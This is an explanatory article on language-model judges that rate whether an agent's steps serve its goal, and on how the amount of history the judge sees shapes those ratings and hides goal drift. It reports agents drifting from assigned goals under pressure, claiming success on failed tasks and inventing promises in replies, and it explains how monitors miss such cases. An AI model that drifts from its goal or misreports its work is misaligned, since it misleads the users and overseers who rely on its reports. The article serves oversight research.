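# How the amount of an agent's history shown to a language-model judge changes its adherence ratings

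## What does a judge see when it rates one step of an agent's run?

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to rate or label the behaviour of an AI system. Developers of AI agents use such judges to check long pieces of work that nobody has time to read, partly to find out whether the agent is still pursuing the goal its user set. The judge's answer depends on what the agent did, but it can also depend on how much of the record the judge was shown, which may be the whole run, the last few steps or a summary.

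### Agents, runs and tokens

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads its instructions and what has happened so far, chooses an action (such as running a program, opening a web page or buying a stock), gets the result and chooses again. Software called a harness runs the loop and passes tool calls and results between the model and the tools. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, according to the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

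A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of one attempt at one task. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of judges' critiques with human verdicts on them, defines it as the combined list of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Each step x_i has an action a_i, a result o_i and often reasoning that the agent wrote before acting.

Language models read text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. The context window is the number of tokens a model can refer to while it produces an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and warns that more context is not automatically better. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages and lists a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Most text-only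 runs fit easily in a window that size, but runs full of screenshots may not. When *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, tried to send whole runs to a judge in one request, several models returned errors over payload size, number of images or context window.

### The adherence rating

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's verdict as a function J(x, C), where x is the thing being evaluated and C is the context supplied with it, such as a rubric, a reference answer or part of a record. Under this definition, an ordinary judge treats x and C as all the evidence there is. It cannot open the file the agent claims to have saved or look up an earlier step it wasn't shown.

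An adherence rating is a verdict on one step. Write it as

s_t = J(g, h_t, a_t)

where g is the goal the agent was assigned, a_t is the action at step t (with any reasoning the agent stated for it), and h_t is the history that the judge gets to read. The score s_t expresses how well the action serves the goal, on a scale such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 5. Plotting s_t against t gives the adherence curve of the run. Note that g is a separate input. A judge that reads only the last few steps still has the original goal in its prompt.

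Most published adherence ratings cover whole runs. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation in which agents try to cross New York while others try to lure them elsewhere, judge models from three providers read a step-by-step transcript that includes the agent's reasoning. They give one score from 1 to 5 for how directly the agent headed for its destination and another for how well it resisted distraction. In *Mimosa Framework* (2026), a system for automated scientific work, a judge gives each run a "Goal Alignment" score between 0 and 1. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unsafe runs, has a check that comes closer to rating a single step. This check, called the "goal constraint", tests whether the user authorized the action. The standard example of a violation is an agent that books a hotel when it was supposed to compare hotels.

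The wording of the question also affects the ratings. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked the same judges two questions about household tasks in a text-based simulator: whether the task would succeed after the action, and whether the action had helped to achieve the goal. With the whole run visible, one judge scored actions that completed a subgoal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing when asked whether the action had helped, but only 0.05 higher when asked whether the task would succeed. Whether the task will succeed has the same correct answer at every step of a finished run, so that question is a poor way to rate adherence.

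People use such ratings for two purposes. The first is to find where a finished run went wrong. Pisupati and colleagues report that their annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes per run even though they only had to review errors a judge had already flagged, so a machine that reads every step is appealing. The second is to monitor a run in progress and intervene. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes supervisors that do this and explains that this is hard because departures from a goal emerge gradually, through actions that each look plausible at the point where they occur.

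### Three ways to fill in h_t

With full history, the judge reads every earlier step word for word:

h_t = (x_1, x_2, …, x_{t−1})

With a sliding window of k steps, it reads only the most recent ones. Counting the step under judgement as one of the k,

h_t = (x_{t−k+1}, …, x_{t−1})

For the first k steps of a run, the two setups are identical. After that, the window drops one old step for each new step it adds.

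With summarized history, a model first condenses the earlier steps into a shorter text. If S is that summarizing model, then

h_t = S(x_1, …, x_{t−1})

or, where the designer keeps the last m steps word for word,

h_t = (S(x_1, …, x_{t−m−1}), x_{t−m}, …, x_{t−1})

The summary differs in kind from the other two because a second model selects what to keep, using its own estimate of importance, so some judging happens before the judge starts. A window cuts by position, so anyone who knows k knows exactly what is missing.

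All three options are in use, though the clearest examples come from related tasks. The *OSWorld-Pro* judge gets the entire run in a single request and labels each step with the subgoals it targets, whether they were feasible at that point and whether the agent made progress on them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six judges that decide whether a phone agent completed its task. One mode of the A3 judge breaks the instruction into necessary sub-goals and looks for each one in a sliding window of screenshots. Another judge, adapted from the web benchmark AgentRewardBench, gets the last screenshot, a list of the elements on the screen and a step-by-step summary of the run. Those two judges return success or failure rather than an adherence rating, but a designer of adherence ratings faces the same choice of what to show the judge.

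### Prefix and hindsight

In all the definitions above, the history shown to the judge stops before step t is over. Prefix judging rates a step from what came before it, while hindsight judging also shows the judge the later steps. Liu and colleagues, who use both terms, write the hindsight score as D(g, τ, t), where D is the judge and τ is the complete run. Their prefix ends with the action at step t and leaves out its result.

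In one of their examples, an agent has to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It puts the mug in cold, takes it out again, walks to the microwave, heats it and returns. To a judge that sees only the run so far, putting the cold mug in the cabinet looks like progress and walking to the microwave looks like wandering off. The walk makes sense once the judge can also see the heating. Across a set of successful runs, showing one judge the rest of each run raised its mean score for the same actions from 0.41 to 0.59.

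A supervisor watching a live run can see only the prefix, meaning the steps so far. Someone auditing a finished run can choose whether to show the judge later steps too, and may do so by accident. For example, a judge that labels all the steps in one request, as in *OSWorld-Pro*, can see step 200 when it labels step 5. Human raters may also see more of the run than the judge does. In *Counsel*, the judge rates each step from the information the agent had at the time, without its own earlier ratings, while the human annotators who check its work see the whole run. When they disagree with the judge, it may be because they have seen later steps.

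### Goal drift, measured in money

Goal drift is an agent's movement away from its assigned goal during a run. Studying it requires a task in which adherence can be quantified. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduces one based on simulated stock trading. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm, and its instructions assign it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Each time step is a trading quarter in which the agent gets new prices and a budget and decides what to buy and sell.

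The simulation then steers the agent towards a competing goal, in this case profit. In some runs, the agent receives news of rivals doing better and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never a direct order to change its goal. In others, the instructions tell it to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal, and the experimenters watch whether it switches back. Each stock is assigned to one of the two goals, so every purchase counts towards one or the other.

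The drift score compares a run in which the agent is under pressure with a baseline run in which it isn't. The score is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its assigned goal at baseline, minus the same share under pressure, or zero if the difference is negative. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal at baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Arike and colleagues repeated each comparison with 20 random seeds and averaged the results. A second score, for inaction, measures how much stock the agent still holds at the end that it should have sold.

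All four models in the study drifted. When the instructions merely stated the goal and messages pushed against it, drift scores ran from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that this was its one and only goal, reduced drift significantly in every case. Under that prompt the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, though the same model had scored above 0.9 with the profit goal and the plain prompt. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. The length of the text mattered less than its content, since padding the context with a repeated token produced little drift in most cases. The paper suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but describes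 the evidence for this as only suggestive.

The experiment is valuable for studying judges because its drift score is calculated from the trades, without a judge. Someone could therefore give the same runs to a judge under each of the three setups and compare the adherence curves with the drift scores. The experiment used a judge only at the end of each run, when agents were asked to state their goal and a language model classified the answers. Agents with higher drift scores more often stated the wrong goal. That is encouraging, but it tests the judge on one label per run, not on ratings of individual steps.

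*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure from messages alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They did much worse when they took over a run in which a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and after the longest inherited runs only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Many of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the wrong stocks they had inherited. A judge that saw only their latest purchases could rate them highly. In a second environment, where the agent decides the order of patients in an emergency-room queue, most models recovered far better, so how readily agents inherit drift seems to depend heavily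 on the task.

Menon and colleagues also changed the yardstick. The 2025 score accumulates over the run, so an early lapse weighs on it for good and a late one barely moves it. Theirs describes the state at each step:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

If an agent has 80% of its money on the assigned goal and 20% on the other goal, its score at that step is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, whatever it did before. This score is the better reference for checking a curve of step-by-step ratings.

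The method works because the agent has few goals and the money is easy to sort by goal. Most tasks offer nothing similar to count, which is why people use judges. Arike and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy an agent with goals so directly opposed or under such obvious pressure.

### An invented run

In a hypothetical run, a trading agent is assigned the goal of cutting emissions. It has the same budget at each of 40 steps and always spends all of it. At step 1 it puts 95% of the money into low-emission stocks and the rest into profitable polluters. The low-emission share then falls by 2 percentage points at each step, dropping below half at step 24 and reaching 17% at step 40. No single step contains a decision to abandon the goal.

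By the per-step formula, drift rises evenly from 0.05 to 0.83. The cumulative score is only 0.39 at the end of the run, even though five dollars in six are then going to the wrong stocks. It compares the 56% of its money that the agent spent on the goal over the whole run with a baseline that stayed at 95%.

Each step takes up 3,000 tokens. At step 40, a judge with full history reads about 120,000 tokens, or some 300 pages, while a judge with a five-step window reads 15,000, or fewer than 40 pages. Rating each of the 40 steps in a separate request takes about 2.5 million input tokens with full history and 570,000 with the window. Both inputs fit comfortably into a current context window, so the case for cutting the history is that it reduces the number of tokens processed, or that the longer text may make the judge worse.

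If the rating is meant to track the amount of money, the correct adherence ratings for this run fall in a straight line from 0.95 to 0.17, regardless of which history the judge reads.

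## How can one tell whether the agent changed or only the judge's view of it?

An adherence curve is supposed to track changes in the agent's action a_t, but the history h_t that the judge reads before rating each action also changes along the curve. If the ratings fall after step 25, the agent may have drifted, or the judge may have started making mistakes that it didn't make earlier, and the curve would look the same in either case.

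With full history, the judge's input grows at every step, from 3,000 tokens to 120,000 in the invented trading run. If the judge makes more errors on longer inputs, as many do, its errors increase with the step number and change the shape of the ratings curve even when the agent behaves the same throughout. Drift research uses full history too. In *Drift No More?* (2025), which studies conversations rather than agent runs, the judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 with the whole conversation so far in its prompt.

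With a sliding window, the judge's input soon stops growing, so its length cannot create a trend in the ratings. But the window omits more of the history as the run continues, and by step 40 a five-step window leaves out 35 steps.

The effect of summarizing the history depends on how the summary is made. A model that summarizes the original steps afresh each time can omit a detail from one summary and include it in a later one. A system that uses less compute updates a running summary, S_t = S(S_{t−1}, x_{t−1}), and later updates can't recover what an earlier one dropped. If each update had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have a 60% chance of surviving ten updates and a 17% chance of surviving 35.

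### How a threefold rise can almost disappear

Suppose that a rating below some cut-off counts as a violation, meaning a step that works against the assigned goal. Let v be the true share of violations, r the judge's recall (the share of true violations it flags) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of good steps it flags). Then

measured violation rate = r·v + f·(1 − v)

Suppose that early in a run, 10% of steps are violations, and the judge has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Late in the run, 30% of steps are violations, but the judge's recall has dropped to 0.4.

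Early: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%

Late: 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 13.4%

The true violation rate has tripled, but the measured rate has risen by only about a quarter. If late recall were 0.3, the measured rate would have fallen slightly, to 10.4%. The judge's errors can also make an unchanged agent appear to drift. If violations stay at 10% and recall at 0.9, but the false-alarm rate rises from 0.02 to 0.15, the measured rate roughly doubles, to 22.5%.

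These numbers are invented, but a fall in recall of that size is plausible. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of web-agent runs and 18% to 48% among the longest third. The judges were assessing task success rather than adherence, and the paper warns that length alone may not explain the drop.

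Someone who knows r and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

v = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the example, the late values of r and f give the right answer, 0.114 / 0.38 = 30%. The early values give 0.114 / 0.88 = 13%. Ameur and colleagues derive the exact error that remains when someone carries error rates over to runs where they don't hold. In the notation used here, it is

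[v·(r_late − r_early) + (1 − v)·(f_late − f_early)] / (r_early − f_early)

which comes to −0.15 / 0.88, or 17 percentage points too low.

The denominator, r − f, is a standard measure of test quality called Youden's J. The smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the same judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's, and that using one correction for both models can make the better one look worse. The same reversal could occur between the trading agent's early and late steps. If the judge's recall is 0.3 on the late steps, applying the early correction to them makes a real rise from 10% to 30% look like a fall from 10% to 9.5%.

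Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not solve the problem. Ameur and colleagues show that a majority vote over independent calls moves every accuracy further from one half, so a judge that is usually wrong about some kind of step becomes wrong more often. Three votes would raise the early recall from 0.9 to 0.97 and lower the late recall from 0.4 to 0.35. The measured rate would then go from 9.8% to 10.6%, showing even less of the rise.

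Knowing r and f for each part of the run would help, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated an evaluation with 48 kinds of run, which differed in length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the runs to be evaluated belonged to a kind with enough labels for its own correction, and the estimated success rates were off by 0.19 on average. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 0.08.

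Having people label a random 12% of the runs under evaluation worked better, reducing the average error to about 0.02. The estimate starts from a prediction for every run. For each labelled run, it then adds the difference between the label and the prediction, divided by the probability of labelling that run, so each labelled run represents about eight. The paper doesn't report how many runs the 12% amounted to, so the amount of labelling the two methods required can't be compared. For an adherence curve, the equivalent would be to label a random sample of steps from each part of the run.

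Without human labels, a low, flat stretch of the defect curve is weak reassurance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about judges that evaluated transaction agents in production with a recall of around 0.2. When such a judge reports almost no defects, the true defect rate could be nearly anything.

### Changing only the history

Human labels can show that the judge has become less accurate, but not whether the history is the cause. Testing that requires holding the run, the judge, the prompt and the rated step fixed while varying only h_t. If the judge rates step 30 at 0.4 with full history and at 0.7 with a window, the agent's behavior cannot explain the difference, because the action is the same in both cases. Known labels, such as those from the drift score in the trading simulation, then show which rating is more accurate.

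Some experiments also manipulate the run itself. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), which tests judges that read images, builds matched versions of a successful run in a simulator. One version removes selected early evidence but keeps the success. In another, a change to the simulated world makes the same actions fail. A good judge should reverse its verdict on the failed version. When evidence is missing, the right verdict depends on what evidence remains, so the paper does not treat that version as only a change of presentation.

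A run in which the agent's adherence stays steady is a useful control, since any trend in its ratings must come from the judge. Giving the judge the same input twice also shows how much its verdicts vary when nothing else changes. In an experiment on clinical agents, Ghafouri (2026, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*) found that repeated verdicts agreed in 93.4% of cases.

The table shows five steps of the trading run. The correct ratings follow from the agent's purchases, and the judge's ratings are made up.

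| Step | Correct rating | Full history | Five-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The **mean score shift** is the average of the new ratings minus the old ones, which is +0.10 for the window. It gives the direction and size of a general change in leniency. But increases and decreases cancel out, so the shift can be zero even when ratings change a lot at every step.

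The **flip rate** is the share of verdicts that change when the judge sees a different amount of history. If ratings below 0.5 count as violations, the verdicts at steps 24 and 32 change, so the flip rate is 40%. Part of any flip rate is noise, which can be measured by having the judge rate identical inputs more than once.

A flip can be an error or a correction. Both flips in the table are errors, because the correct ratings are below 0.5. In the heated-mug task that Liu and colleagues describe, the judge's rating for opening the microwave rose from 0.20 to 0.76 once the judge was shown the rest of the run, and the later rating was better. If 20 of 100 verdicts flip, accuracy may rise by 20 points, fall by 20 or stay the same.

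The **rank shift** is the average number of places an action moves in a run's ranking by rating when the judge sees a different amount of history. In the table it is zero, even though the window's curve is clearly flatter. It is therefore better for finding the worst step in a run than for telling whether adherence fell. Liu and colleagues measured it over 167 runs with 2,849 actions. Showing one judge the immediate result of each action moved the actions by 1.95 places, and showing it the whole run moved them by 3.30. An average run has 17 actions, and shuffling them at random would move them by about 5.6 places, so 3.30 is a substantial reordering.

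Mean score shift, flip rate and rank shift can all be calculated without labels. They can show that the history given to the judge affects its ratings, but not which history produces better ratings.

**Paired discrimination** does use known answers. An experimenter takes a correct run, introduces one fault and has the judge rate both versions separately. If the judge flags only the faulty version in b₁₀ of n pairs and only the clean one in b₀₁, then

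Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

which equals the judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean ones. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall and a Δ of zero. Ghafouri's judges flagged 56% of correct runs when they saw only the final answer, and their Δ was −0.01 for faults that left the answer unchanged.

That result had to be close to zero, because no judge can do better than chance at separating a faulty run from a clean one if the fault doesn't alter the judge's input. The same applies to a sliding window when every altered step lies outside it.

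Ghafouri also included 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal, to check that the judges weren't just reacting to any edit. Paired discrimination works best with a single fault at a known step. This is a drawback for research on drift, because the trading agent moves away from its goal by two percentage points at a time.

### Recall without detection

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading recall can be without the clean runs. In a simulated customer-support desk for refunds, a scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or escalates the case, and replies. To create a faulty run, the software changes one step and replays the altered calls, so the results still come from the simulation. The payment tool will refund an order even if nobody has checked its eligibility,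 so an agent can break the procedure and still reach the right outcome.

The 400 runs consist of 100 clean ones and 50 with each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer identical, character for character:

- The agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy.
- It requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist.
- It skips the eligibility check.
- It refunds an amount that the check didn't authorize.

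The remaining faults change the reply. The agent either stops early or invents a promise, for instance that a courier will collect the item tomorrow.

One judge, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, read only the request and the final reply, which were the same in each faulty run as in its clean original. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of the four faults listed above, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. The flags therefore don't show that it detected any of the faults, and its paired discrimination was zero on all four.

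The judge was reacting to the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 clean cases in which the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occur only in cases where a refund is due, so they had the highest recall, at 74% and 76%. The two faults that occur in every kind of case had a recall of 34%. The differences in recall therefore reflected the kinds of case in which the faults occurred. A difference between early and late steps could arise in the same way if an agent does different kinds of work early and late.

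Sorting the faults by whether they led to the wrong outcome did not help much. The judge's recall was 84% for faults that did and 45% for faults that didn't, but its paired discrimination was only 0.39 and 0.05, respectively.

The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 runs in which the fault left the reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 18% of the invented promises, and almost all of those had the same wording, an apology with a voucher. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero.

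The two Qwen judges differed in both what they saw and what they were instructed to do. To separate these effects, Mohammadi ran all four combinations of view and instructions, after publishing predictions, and added 41 clean runs so that every run with a fault had its clean original.

| What the judge saw | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
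| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When a fault left the reply unchanged, no instruction could make up for the steps the judge did not see. But the instruction also affected what the judge flagged when it saw every step. Told to judge only the reply, it still flagged all 100 skipped checks and wrong amounts, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice. A comparison between full history and a window should use the same instruction for both, because otherwise an effect of the instruction may be mistaken for an effect of the history.

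The study also accidentally shows that recall can change when neither the agent nor the history has changed. Between August and October, Mohammadi switched to a newer version of the software that runs the model. With the same prompt, the reply-only judge gave the same verdict as before on only 289 of the 400 runs. Its recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

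That zero holds for any judge whose input doesn't contain the fault. The other figures come from two small, older models and runs of about six steps, and may be quite different for current models. Injected faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When Qwen2.5 handled 60 cases, automatic checks found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped early. The judge that checks each step flagged 6 of them, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops. The study also varied only whether the judge saw the steps, not how many it saw, and its verdicts were on whole runs.

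### No direct comparison of the three setups

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to give a judge full history, a sliding window and summarized history for the same runs with known drift. Several studies compare two of these formats on related tasks.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark on when to intervene against rogue agents, tested one judge with different amounts of history. The judge's recall was 0.58 when it saw only the current step, 0.60 when it also saw three preceding steps, 0.62 with five and 0.60 with all of them. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which locates the errors that made a run fail, replacing compressed history with simple truncation lowered accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points.

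*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) compares raw runs with condensed evidence from each step as the basis for judging whether phone agents completed their tasks. Given raw runs, one judge had a recall of 1.000 for successful runs, but only 48% of the runs it called successful had succeeded. It was predicting success indiscriminately, which recall alone would not have shown.

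*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. In 81 of its 248 runs, the agent follows a normal run up to a marked step and then departs from its task. The monitors tested include judges that read a single step, a three-step window or the full record. However, the full-record judge is a different system that also retrieves earlier reasoning to guide its verdict, so its results can't isolate the effect of the history. None of these judges reads a summary in place of the earlier steps, and the runs average only 7.9 steps, so a window leaves out little of the history.

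## What does a judge gain from seeing more of the run?

A longer input can give the judge more detail about each step, more of the steps before the one it is rating, or, when it rates in hindsight, some of the steps after it. How much the judge gains depends heavily on what the extra text contains and what the judge is asked.

### What the agent did and what it wrote

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, measured how much judges depend on the record of each step. They collected 1,019 runs, some of them 100 steps long, by agents that operate websites, Windows and Ubuntu desktops or Android phones. Three people labelled each run a success or a failure after reviewing every screenshot, thought and action, and senior reviewers examined the runs on which the three disagreed. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures.

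Twenty-seven models that read both text and images then judged the same runs. By default, they got the full history of the agent's thoughts and actions as text, but only a sliding window of the last five screenshots. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human label on 89.7% of runs.

Twelve of the judges repeated the task with one part of the input missing or changed. The last row of the table is a noise baseline from judges that reread the same input with some randomness in their answers.

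| Change to the judge's input | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| No thoughts or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Actions but no thoughts | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Three screenshots instead of five | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Same input, with randomness | almost none | 6–9% |

Because each verdict is either success or failure, the two columns together reveal how many verdicts got worse and how many got better. Let w be the share that went from right to wrong and b the share that went from wrong to right. When the judges lost all the text,

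w + b = 22.7 and w − b = 7.2

which gives w ≈ 15 and b ≈ 8. Removing the text spoiled about 15 verdicts in every 100 and corrected about 8. The same calculation for the thoughts alone gives about 7 spoiled and 5 corrected. So the agent's stated reasoning influences a fair number of verdicts, but for every seven it makes right, it makes about five wrong.

The actions matter more. On websites, the harm from removing the text was several times the average. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the strings that agents type, which often don't appear in the last few screenshots. If an agent searched for flights on the wrong date at step 3, the results page at step 20 may look normal.

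Extra screenshots added very little. The judges did about as well with the last three screenshots, or with the first and the last two, as with the last five. As the number of screenshots rose from one to sixteen, each judge's accuracy varied by two or three points without a trend. Removing the red circle that marked each click did no harm. These changes flipped the judges' ratings no more often than randomness alone did.

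One result in the same study seems to conflict with this. On the original OSWorld benchmark of desktop tasks, the accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps, and the share of failed runs they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The paper's explanation is that five screenshots can't confirm that a long task is complete. That may be right, but the test with up to sixteen screenshots doesn't support it. However, that test used different tasks and averaged over short and long runs, so it could have hidden a benefit for the long ones.

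*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) also found that adding the agent's thoughts from the five most recent steps brought no significant improvement and made the system slower. But that comparison changed the history for both the agent and the judge at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect on the judge.

All of these figures concern task success, which depends largely on the computer's final state. An adherence rating concerns a particular action, so the text of the actions is probably even more important for it. The effect of screenshots could be the reverse of what it was for task success, because the screenshot at step 12 may be the only evidence of what the agent clicked then, and the last five images of a long run won't include it.

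### When the agent's account is wrong

The agent writes most of the text the judge relies on, and agents sometimes report success when they have failed. In Sun and colleagues' data, two thirds of the judges' errors came from accepting an incomplete task. Accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes three to one overall and about two to one among the strongest judges.

In one example, the task required the agent to run "git status" in a terminal. Neither the command nor its output ever appears on the screen, but the agent's account reads as if it had finished the task, and several judges passed the run.

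A harder subset of 284 runs, 70% of them failures, consists mostly of cases on which the human annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of these runs correctly, no better than marking every run a failure, and the average judge was right on 52%. GPT-4o caught only 17% of the failures. The judges caught planning mistakes more easily than misread screens and misplaced clicks, presumably because a bad plan appears in the agent's thoughts while a misplaced click is visible only in the image. These runs are unusually deceptive by design, so the figures are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary runs.

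Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's text. The ablation fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because we can't tell from a fall in overall accuracy whether judges without the text accept fewer failures.

A judge that sees the agent's steps may still not compare the agent's claims with them. In Mohammadi's experiment, one customer-support agent ended its reply by saying that it had also cancelled a subscription, but none of its steps had done this. The judge, Qwen2.5, went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly and gave its confidence as 0.92. This judge missed 41 invented promises. It discussed the reply in its explanations for 39 of them, and in 11 cases it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

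The same could happen with goal drift. Suppose the trading agent buys shares in an oil company and writes that the purchase supports its low-emission mandate because the company has announced a climate plan. The record contains evidence against that claim, but the agent's explanation gives the judge a reason to ignore it. One precaution is to show the judge the actions and results without the agent's reasoning. Based on the success figures, this lowers accuracy by about two points on average. The drop might be larger for adherence, because the reasoning is sometimes the only clue to why the agent took a step.

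The study also includes a rating close to adherence. For each successful run, the annotators rated what the paper calls alignment, meaning whether every action served the user's intent. Of 439 runs, 380 got the top rating. The other 59 got a middle rating for one or two minor lapses, such as briefly archiving an email the agent had no reason to touch. Each judge's score is the average of its accuracy on the two groups, so a judge that gives every run the same rating gets 50%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 58.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.9%. Most judges gave nearly every run the top rating.

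These judges had the complete text of every action and still did poorly, which suggests that a judge needs more than the evidence to notice small departures from a goal. The test was hard, though, because every run had succeeded and the agents had caused no lasting harm. The paper tested how removing text affected the success verdicts but not the alignment ratings, so how much the text contributes to those ratings is unknown.

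### What later steps reveal

The clearest evidence on hindsight comes from Liu and colleagues, who showed judges more of a run in stages. Their main judge is JEV, a commercial model that responds to a question with a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. JEV scored each action in the 167 runs used to measure the rank shift on whether it had contributed usefully to the goal.

In the first stage, JEV received the run up to and including the action. The second stage added the action's immediate result, and later stages extended this to a quarter, half, three quarters and finally all of the remaining run. Every stage included all the earlier steps and left out the agent's reasoning, so any change in a score comes from what happened after the action.

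The table follows the second half of the heated-mug run.

| Step | Action | Steps so far | With result | With a quarter of the rest | With half of the rest | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
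| 9 | Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 11 | Return to the cabinet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12 | Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Step 6 is the mistake. JEV rates it 0.79 when shown only the steps so far. Adding the immediate result makes the rating less accurate, raising it to 0.90, because the simulator confirms that the mug is now in the cabinet. The score drops only when JEV is shown the agent taking the mug out again, first to 0.52 and then to 0.47.

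With the whole run visible, the placement's rating goes back up to 0.60, which is still too high. The agent had to undo the placement, so it contributed nothing, and the question stated that later success doesn't make an unnecessary detour useful. The mistake also ends up rated higher than the walk to the microwave, which was essential. In this example, seeing the whole run made the ratings more accurate, but they were still wrong.

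In the "steps so far" column, the ratings fall from 0.79 to about 0.2, stay there for three steps while the agent repairs its error, and then recover. On an adherence curve, this repair would look like a short episode of drift. A supervisor that intervened whenever a rating fell below 0.3 would have let the mistake through and interrupted the repair. In the "whole run" column, all seven actions score at least 0.5.

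The same model makes a similar mistake when it chooses actions itself. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which an agent was at the destination with an object it still had to heat, clean or cool. JEV gave a 64% probability to putting the object down immediately and only 15% to the actions that had to come first. When they removed the placement from the goal, leaving only a task such as heating the mug, the probability of the necessary actions rose to 78%. The model could identify the right action, but it favored the easier placement step when the goal included it. Judges that see only the steps so far seem prone to the same error.

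It is less clear how often this happens in other kinds of work. The runs come from a simulated household and last at most 30 actions. They also all ended in success, so later steps would tend to make earlier ones look better. Someone auditing for goal drift would need to know whether hindsight lowers the ratings of plausible actions in runs that failed, and the experiment doesn't show this.

### The question changes what hindsight is worth

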